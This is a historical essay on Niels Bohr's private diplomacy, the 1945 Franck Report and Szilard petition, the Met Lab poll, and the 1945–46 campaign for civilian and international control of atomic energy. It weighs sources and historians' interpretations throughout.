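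Bush's opinions were much nearer to Bohr's than he realised. He told Roosevelt that almost everything about the bomb should be disclosed at the end of the war, or once it had been used, and that he hoped the Soviets would take part in the scientific discussion. Because Cherwell was in the room, he did not mention his fear that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Moscow. The next day, according to the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush and Groves agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work. Bush was alarmed instead that Roosevelt had been settling post-war atomic policy with Churchill without consulting his own advisers.

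Clearer prose from Bohr might not have changed the outcome, though. Clause two of the agreement shows that Roosevelt and Churchill wanted to keep the bomb in American and British hands after the war, and Bohr's plan would have ended that. Officials outside their small circle had not seen the policy, so they could hardly challenge it. After Roosevelt's death the Americans had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. The State Department's printed text, attached to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, replaces the clause about Bohr with a row of dots.

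### Why he worked in private, and the price

Bohr had preferred private approaches long before secrecy required them. When Rutherford asked him in the 1930s to sign a joint appeal for Kapitza's return, Bohr replied that it might offend the Soviet authorities and that a personal appeal from a scientist they respected would do better. Four years later, when Lev Landau disappeared from view in the Soviet Union, Bohr wrote directly to Stalin. The bomb gave him a further reason to work privately, because only heads of government could make the offer he had in mind, and they had to make it before governments became committed to their positions. Oppenheimer said that Bohr believed in statesmen and did not care much for committees.

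This method made the plan depend on two men and a handful of go-betweens, and left no way to correct the two men's mistakes. The suspicion of Bohr soon faded, but by then it had ended his communication with Roosevelt. He wanted to speak to Stimson but never managed to. Roosevelt died in April 1945, perhaps without reading the March memorandum. A public campaign during the war was hardly a better choice, because it would have been illegal and would have destroyed the confidence that Bohr was asking governments to build. Working through Bush and Stimson might have been better, since both came to see relations with the Soviet Union as central and Bush had regular access to the president.

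Bohr had more success with other physicists. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, finds Bohr's thinking plainly visible in the plan for international control that Oppenheimer helped write in 1946. Bohr was disappointed with that plan because it did not put openness at its centre.

### The visit from Terletsky

Bohr returned to Denmark after the bombing of Hiroshima. *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr* (Physics World, 1998) describes an unconfirmed report that the British passed to him in September 1945. According to the report, the Soviets planned to lure him to Bornholm, a Danish island their troops occupied, and abduct him. Bohr doubted it, remarking that recent atomic work was less secret than people supposed, but he promised not to go to Bornholm.

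In November 1945 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Bohr's institute with greetings from Moscow. *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945) explains that Bohr seemed worth approaching because he was known as a "staunch supporter of the international exchange of scientific achievements". Terletsky met Bohr on 14 and 16 November and asked him 22 questions that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had prepared with colleagues.

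Wellerstein compared Bohr's answers with the Smyth Report, the American government's account of the project, published that August, and found essentially nothing new in them. When Terletsky asked how many neutrons each fission releases, a number needed to calculate the critical mass, Bohr said only that it was more than two and that the precise figure was unimportant. He also said he did not know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of, which Wellerstein believes was a lie. Bohr spoke at length only when Terletsky asked about defence against atomic bombs. According to the Soviet record, published as the Wilson Center's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), he replied that international control was the only defence and that no country could keep atomic energy to itself for long.

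Another article, *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, claims that this interview gave Moscow the missing information for its bomb, and cites Kurchatov's assessment as proof. That assessment, *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (Kurchatov, 1945), is weak evidence. It says in a few lines that Bohr gave definite answers to the general questions, that one expert was satisfied about the methods of separating uranium, and that a remark about the bomb's effectiveness needed study. Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov was trying to keep Beria happy. Bohr's answers are public and can be checked against the Smyth Report, so Wellerstein's reading is much stronger. Bohr gave the Soviet visitor the same political argument he had given Roosevelt and withheld the technical details.

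### From Marshall to the Open Letter

Aaserud notes that, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, The Times printed an article in which Bohr gave the essence of his views but did not mention his wartime diplomacy. Bohr still preferred to approach statesmen in private, although secrecy no longer required it. He raised his ideas with American officials in 1946, and on 17 May 1948 he sent a memorandum to George Marshall, the Secretary of State, before conversations in Washington that June. He had by then changed the order of his argument to put openness first. Because the talks on atomic control had stalled for lack of trust, he argued, the United States should begin by offering immediate access, on a mutual basis, to information of any kind about conditions in each country.

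He argued that the offer would help even if Moscow refused it, because it would rally people everywhere and a government that rejected it would in effect be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. This argument is in some tension with the warning of 1945, when Bohr wanted an approach so early and friendly that nobody could mistake it for pressure. The 1948 version would deliberately put a reluctant government in "a position difficult to maintain".

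Marshall listened to Bohr at length. Bohr hoped Marshall would tell the United Nations Assembly in Paris that the United States was ready to do away with secrets, but Marshall did not. American officials had come to see the atomic deadlock as a symptom of a larger problem, which the Department of State's *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire of August 2, 1948* identified that month as the Soviet Union's whole attitude towards the world community.

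Bohr made his approaches to governments public only in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the American decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb. In his Open Letter, dated 9 June, he described his wartime efforts but not how they had ended, and called on people in every country to demand an "open world". The Korean War began sixteen days later. Bohr then went back to approaching governments confidentially, with little success.

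He also refused to join the best-known public appeals. In 1950, a Moscow-aligned peace movement led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie issued the Stockholm Appeal, which called for the abolition of atomic weapons. Aaserud reports that Bohr objected strongly and insisted that any approach start with a full exchange of information between nations. This followed from his argument, because without openness neither side would know whether the other had obeyed a ban.

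In April 1955 Bertrand Russell proposed Bohr as a signatory of what became the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war. Einstein (1955) approved the list of proposed signatories in *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. Nickerson (2013) shows in *Taking a Stand* that Russell believed eminent scientists of opposing politics would carry special weight if they spoke together. Bohr declined for much the same reason as in 1950. He had never shared Russell's faith in joint declarations, and this one did not put openness first.

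### What telling Stalin could have changed

Soviet intelligence had learned of the Manhattan Project during the war, so Stalin would have learned from an official announcement only that Roosevelt was willing to discuss it. Without one, he knew that his allies were building a powerful weapon and hiding it from him, and he could infer that it might be meant for use against the Soviet Union. At Potsdam, a week after the test in New Mexico, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and casually mentioned that the United States had a powerful new weapon, but proposed nothing. Oppenheimer said that this was "carrying casualness rather far".

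There are good reasons to doubt that an earlier approach would have worked. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr and wanted to believe him, said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope". In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian traces the start of the Soviet bomb project to the Second World War. The work began before the American monopoly existed, though the Soviet journal that printed Bohr's letter in 1985 blamed that monopoly for forcing Soviet physicists to build the bomb.

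Openness would also have required Stalin to give up far more than Roosevelt, because Stalin's rule depended on controlling what people inside and outside the country could know. Bohr acknowledged this imbalance in 1950, writing that opening borders to information would demand greater changes from countries whose new social systems had grown up "in temporary seclusion". He thought other countries should help them through those changes, but this would probably not have reassured Stalin.

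Officially informing the Soviet Union might even have sped up its bomb project. Soviet leaders did not fully trust what they learned from spies or American publications, which is partly why they sent Terletsky to ask Bohr about methods that the Smyth Report had already described. A message from Roosevelt in 1944 would have confirmed that the bomb was real and probably close. Stalin greatly expanded his project after Hiroshima, and such a message might have led him to do so a year earlier.

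In Bohr's defence, the first step he proposed was small. In his March 1945 memorandum, he suggested only asking each government what its attitude would be if the known prospects of atomic physics were realised, which required no designs, production figures or dates. If Stalin refused to discuss it, the Allies would have lost little, since they would mainly have confirmed a secret he already knew, and they would have learned something about his intentions while they were still fighting on the same side. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr once jokingly called the idea "another experimental arrangement". Oppenheimer also thought that acting on Bohr's advice could have benefited the Americans whatever Stalin did, by freeing them of a sense of omnipotence and of delusions about how well secrecy worked. Anderson, who knew both the proposal and the politics first-hand, told Oppenheimer shortly before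 his death that he had never reconciled himself to its rejection.

Stalin would very probably have built the bomb anyway, as the doubters argue, but their doubts are less convincing as reasons not to approach the Soviet Union. An approach had a small chance of changing the terms on which the powers later negotiated. Its main risk was that the Soviet effort would start earlier, but Bohr rightly thought that secrecy could not prevent that effort. On balance the approach was worth trying, but only as the limited enquiry that Bohr described in March 1945. An offer of full openness would have required the American and British governments to give up their own military secrets, and neither showed any sign of willingness to do so.

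## The Chicago scientists' dissent in 1945

Bohr tried to change policy by persuading two heads of government. In the summer of 1945, scientists at the Met Lab tried from much lower down, first with a report to the Secretary of War and then with a petition to the president. Their work had slowed by then, but the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), the younger scientists got round the order by booking a small room with a large anteroom and talking in the anteroom while they supposedly waited.

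Szilard had already tried to reach the White House. When Roosevelt died on 12 April, a letter from Einstein asking him to see Szilard lay unopened on his desk. Szilard then tried to see Truman but got an appointment with James Byrnes, who would soon become Secretary of State. Szilard wanted to discuss international control, but as he remembered it, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable in Eastern Europe.

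An official channel opened at the end of May. Stimson had set up the secret Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, with a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley. On 31 May the Committee agreed that the panel could tell colleagues that the Committee existed. The next day it advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton reported this advice in Chicago, but Byers thinks he kept it to himself. The report the Chicago scientists then wrote fits her version better, because they treated the use of the bomb as an open question.

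### The argument of the Franck Report

James Franck, who had resigned his Göttingen chair in 1933, chaired the committee of seven that completed the report on 11 June 1945 (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist, drafted it and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb.

The committee began by asking whether the United States could be safe without an international agreement. Like Bohr, it expected secrecy to protect the country for only a few years. It added that the project's own scientists would scatter to universities after the war and keep working on related problems. Controlling uranium ore would not work either, because although Western powers held the largest known deposits, the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was likely to have some of its own.

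The United States could still hope to rely on its industry, which could build more and better bombs than any other country's. The Franck committee replied that a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack. An enemy could hide bombs in American cities in advance, and fear of being outnumbered might tempt it to strike first. Destroying a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each would be a staggering blow. Without an international agreement, the only defence the committee could think of was to move industry and people out of the big cities, which it knew was unlikely to happen.

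An agreement therefore mattered more than anything else. The committee thought that every great power would want one and that only "lack of mutual trust" stood in the way, so how the world first learned of the bomb could be decisive. If the United States dropped it on Japan without warning, the Soviet Union, and even allied and neutral countries, would find it hard to believe that Americans wanted to abolish the weapon. The committee proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and would give it up under proper supervision.

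Franck's committee did not rule out using the bomb on Japan. It would have accepted use after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. American Diplomacy's *false dissenters* (2001) complains that several historians reprinted the report without its conditional passages. The complaint is fair, since the shortened text looks more absolute than the original.

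The committee then argued that readers who thought international control was hopeless had even more reason to delay using the bomb, and should oppose even the demonstration in the desert. It expected the arms race to begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. The United States had needed about three years for the first stage of production, the slow and expensive manufacture of uranium-235 and plutonium. In a second stage, it would convert the common forms of uranium and thorium into bomb material, which would give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the committee thought, the country was better off if its rivals had to guess whether a bomb worked.

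The committee argued that a surprise attack could ruin international control if control was possible, and would start the arms race too soon if it was not. The second argument requires no concern for any country except the United States, so someone with no interest in scientific internationalism could accept it.

But both halves leave out the cost of a longer war with Japan, which the committee mentioned only to say that future benefits might outweigh it. The first half also assumes that Stalin still trusted his allies, although he already knew they were hiding the bomb from him. In its summary, the committee itself listed ways delay could backfire: Americans might not support further work on a weapon they had never seen, leaks might start the race anyway, and secrecy might breed distrust. Soviet espionage made the last two objections stronger than the committee knew. But Stalin greatly expanded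 his project only after Hiroshima, so keeping the bomb secret might still have gained the Americans some time.

The committee forecast that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima, which is very close to the upper end of the first range. The match is partly luck, because the committee assumed that Soviet scientists would start after the first demonstration and retrace the American steps by themselves. They had started earlier and had help from spies, and they still took four years. The forecast for drawing even is harder to judge. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, only a year after the United States, but took far longer to match the number of American weapons.

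The committee's predictions about the bomb itself were less accurate. It placed an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later had about that power, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). The committee also doubted that the small, inefficient first bombs would break Japan's will to fight.

### What the censors removed

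For decades most readers knew the Franck Report from an altered text. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Manhattan Project to declassify it, to help the Chicago scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy at home. Officials sent back eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had co-founded, printed the censored version that May. Wellerstein (2012) compared it with the original in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

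Some of the changes had a plausible security motive. The censors took out references to thorium, which Groves had secretly been trying to corner. They also changed a line calling the bomb "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb to read "thousand", probably because a million hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes were purely political:

- They cut the statement that the way the world first learned of the bomb was of "great, perhaps fateful importance".
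- They cut the warning that a surprise attack "may easily destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement.
- Where the committee did not want the decision "left to military tacticians alone", they substituted a milder phrase about considerations of military tactics.
- They cut the closing appeal to treat the use of the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy.
- They blotted out one sentence completely, with ink and typed x's.

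The Franck Report explained that scientists had built the bomb for fear of Germany, then warned that using it early and unannounced might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". The historian Alex Wellerstein found an original copy in the National Archives in 2014 and managed to read the censored sentence. He is not completely sure of the word "nascent", but he is sure that the sentence had no security relevance after the war.

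The cuts removed a step of the argument, the committee's plainest statement of why the first use might decide the prospects for control. Readers in 1946 still learned that the committee had wanted a demonstration. American officials were drafting their proposal for international control in those same months.

Somebody also updated the text. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), an edited version that is still online, gives 20,000 tons as a possible present yield instead of a future one, and omits the doubt about whether the first bombs could defeat Japan. It also omits the passage on the second stage of production, which was the technical basis for arguing for delay. Wellerstein could not determine who made the changes missing from the official list.

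### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington himself. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023), officials told him falsely that Stimson was out of town, and the Army then seized and classified the report, which never reached Stimson. The seizure is doubtful because the report was already marked secret, and Byers describes a memo of 12 June in which Compton forwarded it to Stimson. It is uncertain whether Stimson read it.

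Compton's memo to Stimson did not help the report's case. He wrote that the Scientific Panel would look at the report and reply within days, and complained that it left out two considerations, one of them the lives that military use of the bomb might save. Byers points out that the report did mention this. But it did so very briefly, and Compton was right that this was the weak point of its case.

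On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that the first use of the bomb should promote good international relations, and that they also recognised an "obligation to our nation" to help save American lives. They reported that their colleagues were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others thought that immediate military use would save lives and improve the chances of peace, because they cared more about preventing war than about getting rid of one weapon. The panel leaned towards the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Compton later wrote that Lawrence had been reluctant and needed persuading.

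The panel also recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress and would welcome suggestions for cooperation. Accounts of the panel's reply often leave out this recommendation, which was close to what Bohr had wanted. On 21 June, according to Gosling, the Interim Committee accepted the advice on military use but decided that Truman would only mention to the allies, at his July meeting in Germany, that a new weapon was coming.

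The panel was mainly asking what would end the war, while Franck's committee was mainly asking what would help to control the weapon afterwards. The panel had no reply to the argument that anyone pessimistic about international control should favour delay, and the committee never showed that a demonstration would make Japan surrender. An official who read both papers would still have had to decide how many lives to risk for a better chance of control.

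At the end of their reply, the four physicists disclaimed any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power, which is an odd thing to add to a recommendation to use a weapon. Franck and his colleagues had opened their report with much the same disclaimer, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. They did not claim to speak with authority on policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

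Both positions are partly right. Physicists had no better claim than other citizens to decide how a war should end. But in June 1945 other citizens could not take part in the decision, and the officials who could had no experience of atomic war either. Modesty about their political competence was therefore a poor reason for the physicists to stay silent. It would be a better reason in an open debate, where people who know more about war and diplomacy can respond.

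Not everyone who favoured military use put their country above humanity. Byers quotes Compton's memoirs, in which Compton recalls asking Groves whether he would place the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves said that mankind came first, then challenged Compton to name any agency that could do more for it than the United States. This argument justifies national loyalty by its benefit to humanity, so anyone who accepts it will rarely see the two loyalties conflict. Compton admired the answer and apparently saw no conflict. Franck's committee, however, did not trust any one country, including its own, to hold such a weapon safely.

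### Szilard's petition

In July Szilard stopped arguing on policy grounds. His first petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), is dated 3 July and calls atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". It compares American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier, and asks the president to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

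Szilard sent copies of the petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small but wanted scientists to go on record on moral grounds. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who protested would have risked their lives and liberty. Scientists on the project ran no such risk, he argued, so they had less excuse for staying silent.

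Szilard then softened the text to win more support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), drops the passage about ruthlessness. It asks Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States has published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. Even then, it asks him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. It adds that the American lead in atomic power brings "the obligation of restraint". Szilard was now asking for conditions on the bomb's use, as Franck's committee had.

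Sources disagree about how many people signed Szilard's petition. The best evidence is the archive copy, which lists 70 names, including Szilard's. The figure of 69 probably leaves him out. Szilard told Compton that there were 67, and the published edition of his papers gives 68. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* gives 88, which looks like a confusion with Oak Ridge, where scientists signed their own text asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Howard Gest, who signed the Oak Ridge text, wrote in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that a popular history gave 88 as the number of Oak Ridge signatures, but he counted only 67 on the originals. Including 18 more names on a version of 13 July, he put the total across Chicago and Oak Ridge at about 152.

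Teller refused to sign Szilard's petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that nobody could outlaw any one weapon and that the only hope was to get rid of war. He thought using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing", since it could convince people that the next war would be fatal. He argued that scientists had no special right to a say in how the bomb was used just because they happened to have built it. He believed that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, so the only cause he felt entitled to support was an end to secrecy.

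Teller's principle is attractive, but he expected the secrecy to end only when the military situation allowed, and by then the public would be judging something already done. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos until Oppenheimer talked him out of it, and he later said he regretted taking the advice. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's evidence that Teller and Oppenheimer had agreed all along, and Teller's letter supports this.

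The Army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, saying it implied that a usable bomb existed. Szilard was also wrong about the risk of speaking up. He assured his colleagues on 4 July that they could do so safely. That same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell asking what Szilard had said to him in Washington in 1943. Groves could have had Szilard charged under the Espionage Act if Szilard had given away secrets. Cherwell, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford, gave Groves nothing to use, replying that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". The letters are printed as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

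Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton in a sealed envelope, which he wanted opened only by the person authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and an official there filed it. According to a War Department memo of May 1946, which Gest found in the same file, nobody sent it on because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to express their views through the Scientific Panel.

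After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The Army did not declassify the petition until 1958. Two lists in the archive file, probably from 1945 and 1946, sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and note when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, takes this as a sign of retaliation. The suspicion is reasonable, but the lists do not show that anyone lost a job for signing.

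### The Met Lab poll

While the petition was circulating, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to poll its scientists. Section chiefs showed people five options one at a time, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
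| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

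JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the number of scientists at about 250. Daniels left out two divisions and estimated that two-thirds of the rest voted, which implies a total closer to 225. His memo, as transcribed, dates the ballot to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The most likely date is Thursday 12 July, because JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the New Mexico test of 16 July. If so, the scientists voted without knowing whether the plutonium bomb would work.

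People have summarised the figures in three ways. Some added the first three options and presented the total, 87%, as the share in favour of military use. Nichols added the first two and got 61% for using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and got 72% for a demonstration first. All three sums are correct, but the 87% is the most misleading, because it counts people who wanted to set off a bomb in an American desert, with Japanese observers watching, as supporters of military use. They accepted full use if Japan still refused to surrender, which is different from wanting the bomb dropped on a city without warning.

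The second option, the most popular, was also badly worded. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over a remote base or the destruction of a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Since the voters didn't say which they meant, it is impossible to tell from the poll how many would have approved of bombing Hiroshima. But only 15% chose the option that set no conditions, and only 13% opposed all military use. Szilard's softened petition was probably closer to what most of his colleagues thought than his first one.

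The result does not seem to have troubled Compton. When Washington asked for his own opinion on 23 July, he answered, "My vote is with the majority", and added that the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than needed to bring about surrender.

### Could the dissent have changed the decision?

The dissent had little chance because it came so late. The Interim Committee gave its advice ten days before Franck's committee finished its report. Byers writes that historians believe Truman decided on the day of that advice, after meeting Byrnes, and that Stimson treated the matter as settled in his diary entry for 6 June. By the time Szilard's final petition was ready, Truman was in Germany and the test had succeeded.

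Burr describes a disagreement among historians about whether Truman made a real decision. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one not to override existing plans. Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin think he made a genuine choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare. The Chicago scientists had poor prospects on either view. If use was the default, they needed someone powerful to reopen the question. If Truman was choosing with the Soviet Union in mind, as Alperovitz believes, his advisers included Byrnes, who hoped to gain the advantage that Franck's committee thought dangerous.

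Better access might not have helped either. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from its advice to attack without warning. Gest quotes an account in which Bard then met Truman at the White House and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the matter carefully. Truman also told Clark Clifford, later his adviser, that he had considered a demonstration but decided it would not be enough after so terrible a war. This recollection dates from long afterwards, but it is consistent with what Truman did.

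A demonstration would also have used up one of very few weapons. In April, Groves had told Truman to expect the first uranium bomb around 1 August and a plutonium bomb later that month. Byers rightly replies that there was time for a demonstration before the invasion planned for 1 November, but the war would have continued in the meantime. Szilard himself thought the United States should have negotiated, since Japan was already looking for a way out, and said in 1960 that a demonstration was not the real issue. Historians still dispute whether Japan would have surrendered on terms the Allies could accept.

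The scientists had their best chance of influencing policy before 31 May. On 29 May General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, warned of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the bomb. If the Franck Report had existed then, Marshall might have found in it a strategic reason for his unease, and the Interim Committee would have had to consider the case for delay before giving its advice. Even then, the report would probably have affected the choice of target or the warning to Japan more than the decision to use the bomb. But the scientists could hardly have written it in time, because Compton was not free to tell them about the Committee until the end of May.

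Groves's handling of the petition therefore probably changed nothing in August 1945, but the War Department's excuse for it is still poor. The Scientific Panel's reply had given the Chicago scientists' opinion one sentence and left out their argument for delay, which was the part most likely to interest officials who did not believe in international control.

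## The campaign for international control, 1945–1946

After Hiroshima, scientists could say in public much of what Franck's committee had written in secret. That autumn, groups from the Manhattan Project sites joined to form what soon became the Federation of American Scientists, and in December the Chicago scientists launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wanted an international agreement on atomic energy and a domestic law that would take control of it away from the Army. Within a year they had the law, but the international agreement had little chance of success.

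Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study these years for lessons about AI. They quote the historian Jessica Wang on the thirty or so scientists who went to Washington between October and December 1945 and gained influence far beyond their numbers. The public was harder to persuade. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. Scientists kept explaining that there was no single secret to keep, since the basic physics was in print and the rest was industrial skill and money, but few people seem to have believed them.

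They were also arguing against Groves, who usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. People trusted his estimate because he had access to the most secret information. The estimate depended partly on an effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he hid that effort even from other officials. In December 1945 he claimed that the trust doing the buying controlled 97% of world output. The buying did not stop the Soviet Union, but at the time nobody outside his circle could check whether it would.

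### The McMahon Act

In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have allowed serving military officers to run the atomic energy program, and it set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Most rank-and-file scientists opposed it, but it had the support of Bush, Oppenheimer and James Conant, the chemist who had been Bush's deputy in wartime research.

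Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and the scientists campaigned for it. In February 1946, reports of Soviet spies strengthened the position of members of Congress who wanted tighter secrecy and a role for the military. Truman signed the amended bill, known as the Atomic Energy Act or the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946.

The Act gave the scientists the civilian control they wanted. Five civilian commissioners took over the plants and laboratories from the Army, with a committee of scientists to advise them. The armed services got only a liaison committee.

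The scientists got much less on secrecy. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing their materials, or using those materials for power. This data stayed secret until the commissioners released it, and lawyers later read the definition as covering new discoveries from the moment anyone made them. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act also forbade exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, even though Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that collaboration would continue after the war. Few policymakers in Washington knew of that promise.

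In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the Chicago political scientist John Mark Hansen praises the campaign as a model for AI researchers. One lesson he draws is that civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology in a transparent democratic process. The Act established civilian control but not transparency. Even Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs the country had, so voters could hardly judge atomic policy.

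According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on the domestic law than on examining their government's plans for international control. The fight over the law also divided the scientists and encouraged conservatives who sided with the military on it to do the same on international control.

### World government

Some scientists thought an agreement on atomic energy would not be enough. Einstein called for a world government that would control nuclear weapons, among other things. It would have to take over the power to make war, which international control of atomic energy would have left with national governments. After two world wars, and with the United Nations just founded, many people were willing to listen to such ideas, but most officials were not. George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on the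 Soviet Union, met members of the scientists' movement in August 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

Internationalists did not always reach peaceful conclusions. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. A man who heard him speak remembered him going further and arguing for an attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, because a later war would be infinitely worse. This argument was cosmopolitan because it weighed the harm to everyone from war now against the harm from war later, but it also called for one country to use its atomic monopoly to coerce another.

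Scientists who campaigned in public attracted suspicion. In 1947 Szilard published an open letter in the *Bulletin* urging Stalin to speak directly to the American people about international control. The Justice Department considered prosecuting him under the Logan Act, which bars private citizens from negotiating with foreign governments that are in a dispute with the United States. The FBI eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on Einstein.

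### Why inspection would not be enough

The American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control in November 1945, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes, by now Secretary of State, needed a policy to present to the commission. In January 1946 he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Bush, Conant and Groves among its members. Zaidi and Dafoe think he appointed it partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress.

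Acheson's committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. Three were company executives, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, who taught the rest how atomic energy worked and then wrote most of the draft. The group visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked almost full time for seven weeks and finished on 16 March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, was the most detailed plan anyone produced in these years.

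The obvious scheme was a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to enforce it. Bush had proposed United Nations inspections in November 1945, and the consultants began with the same idea. They gave it up because peaceful and military work follow the same path most of the way. A reactor that makes power can also make plutonium, so an inspector at a national plant would have to find out what its owners intended to do with the product. The consultants expected this to fail for several reasons:

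- A single plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters and accounts. They would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students.
- Inspectors who did no research would fall behind. Nobody can look for a device whose principle they have never heard of.
- Good scientists would not want the job. The consultants thought that policing alone offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".
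- The inspectors' presence would be a standing challenge to the host country's good faith. Each country would suspect that the others were cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants cared most about the last of these problems. Better instruments might help inspectors measure uranium, but they would not stop governments from competing for it. As long as each country ran its own plants, it would want to be ready in case the treaty failed.

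### The Atomic Development Authority

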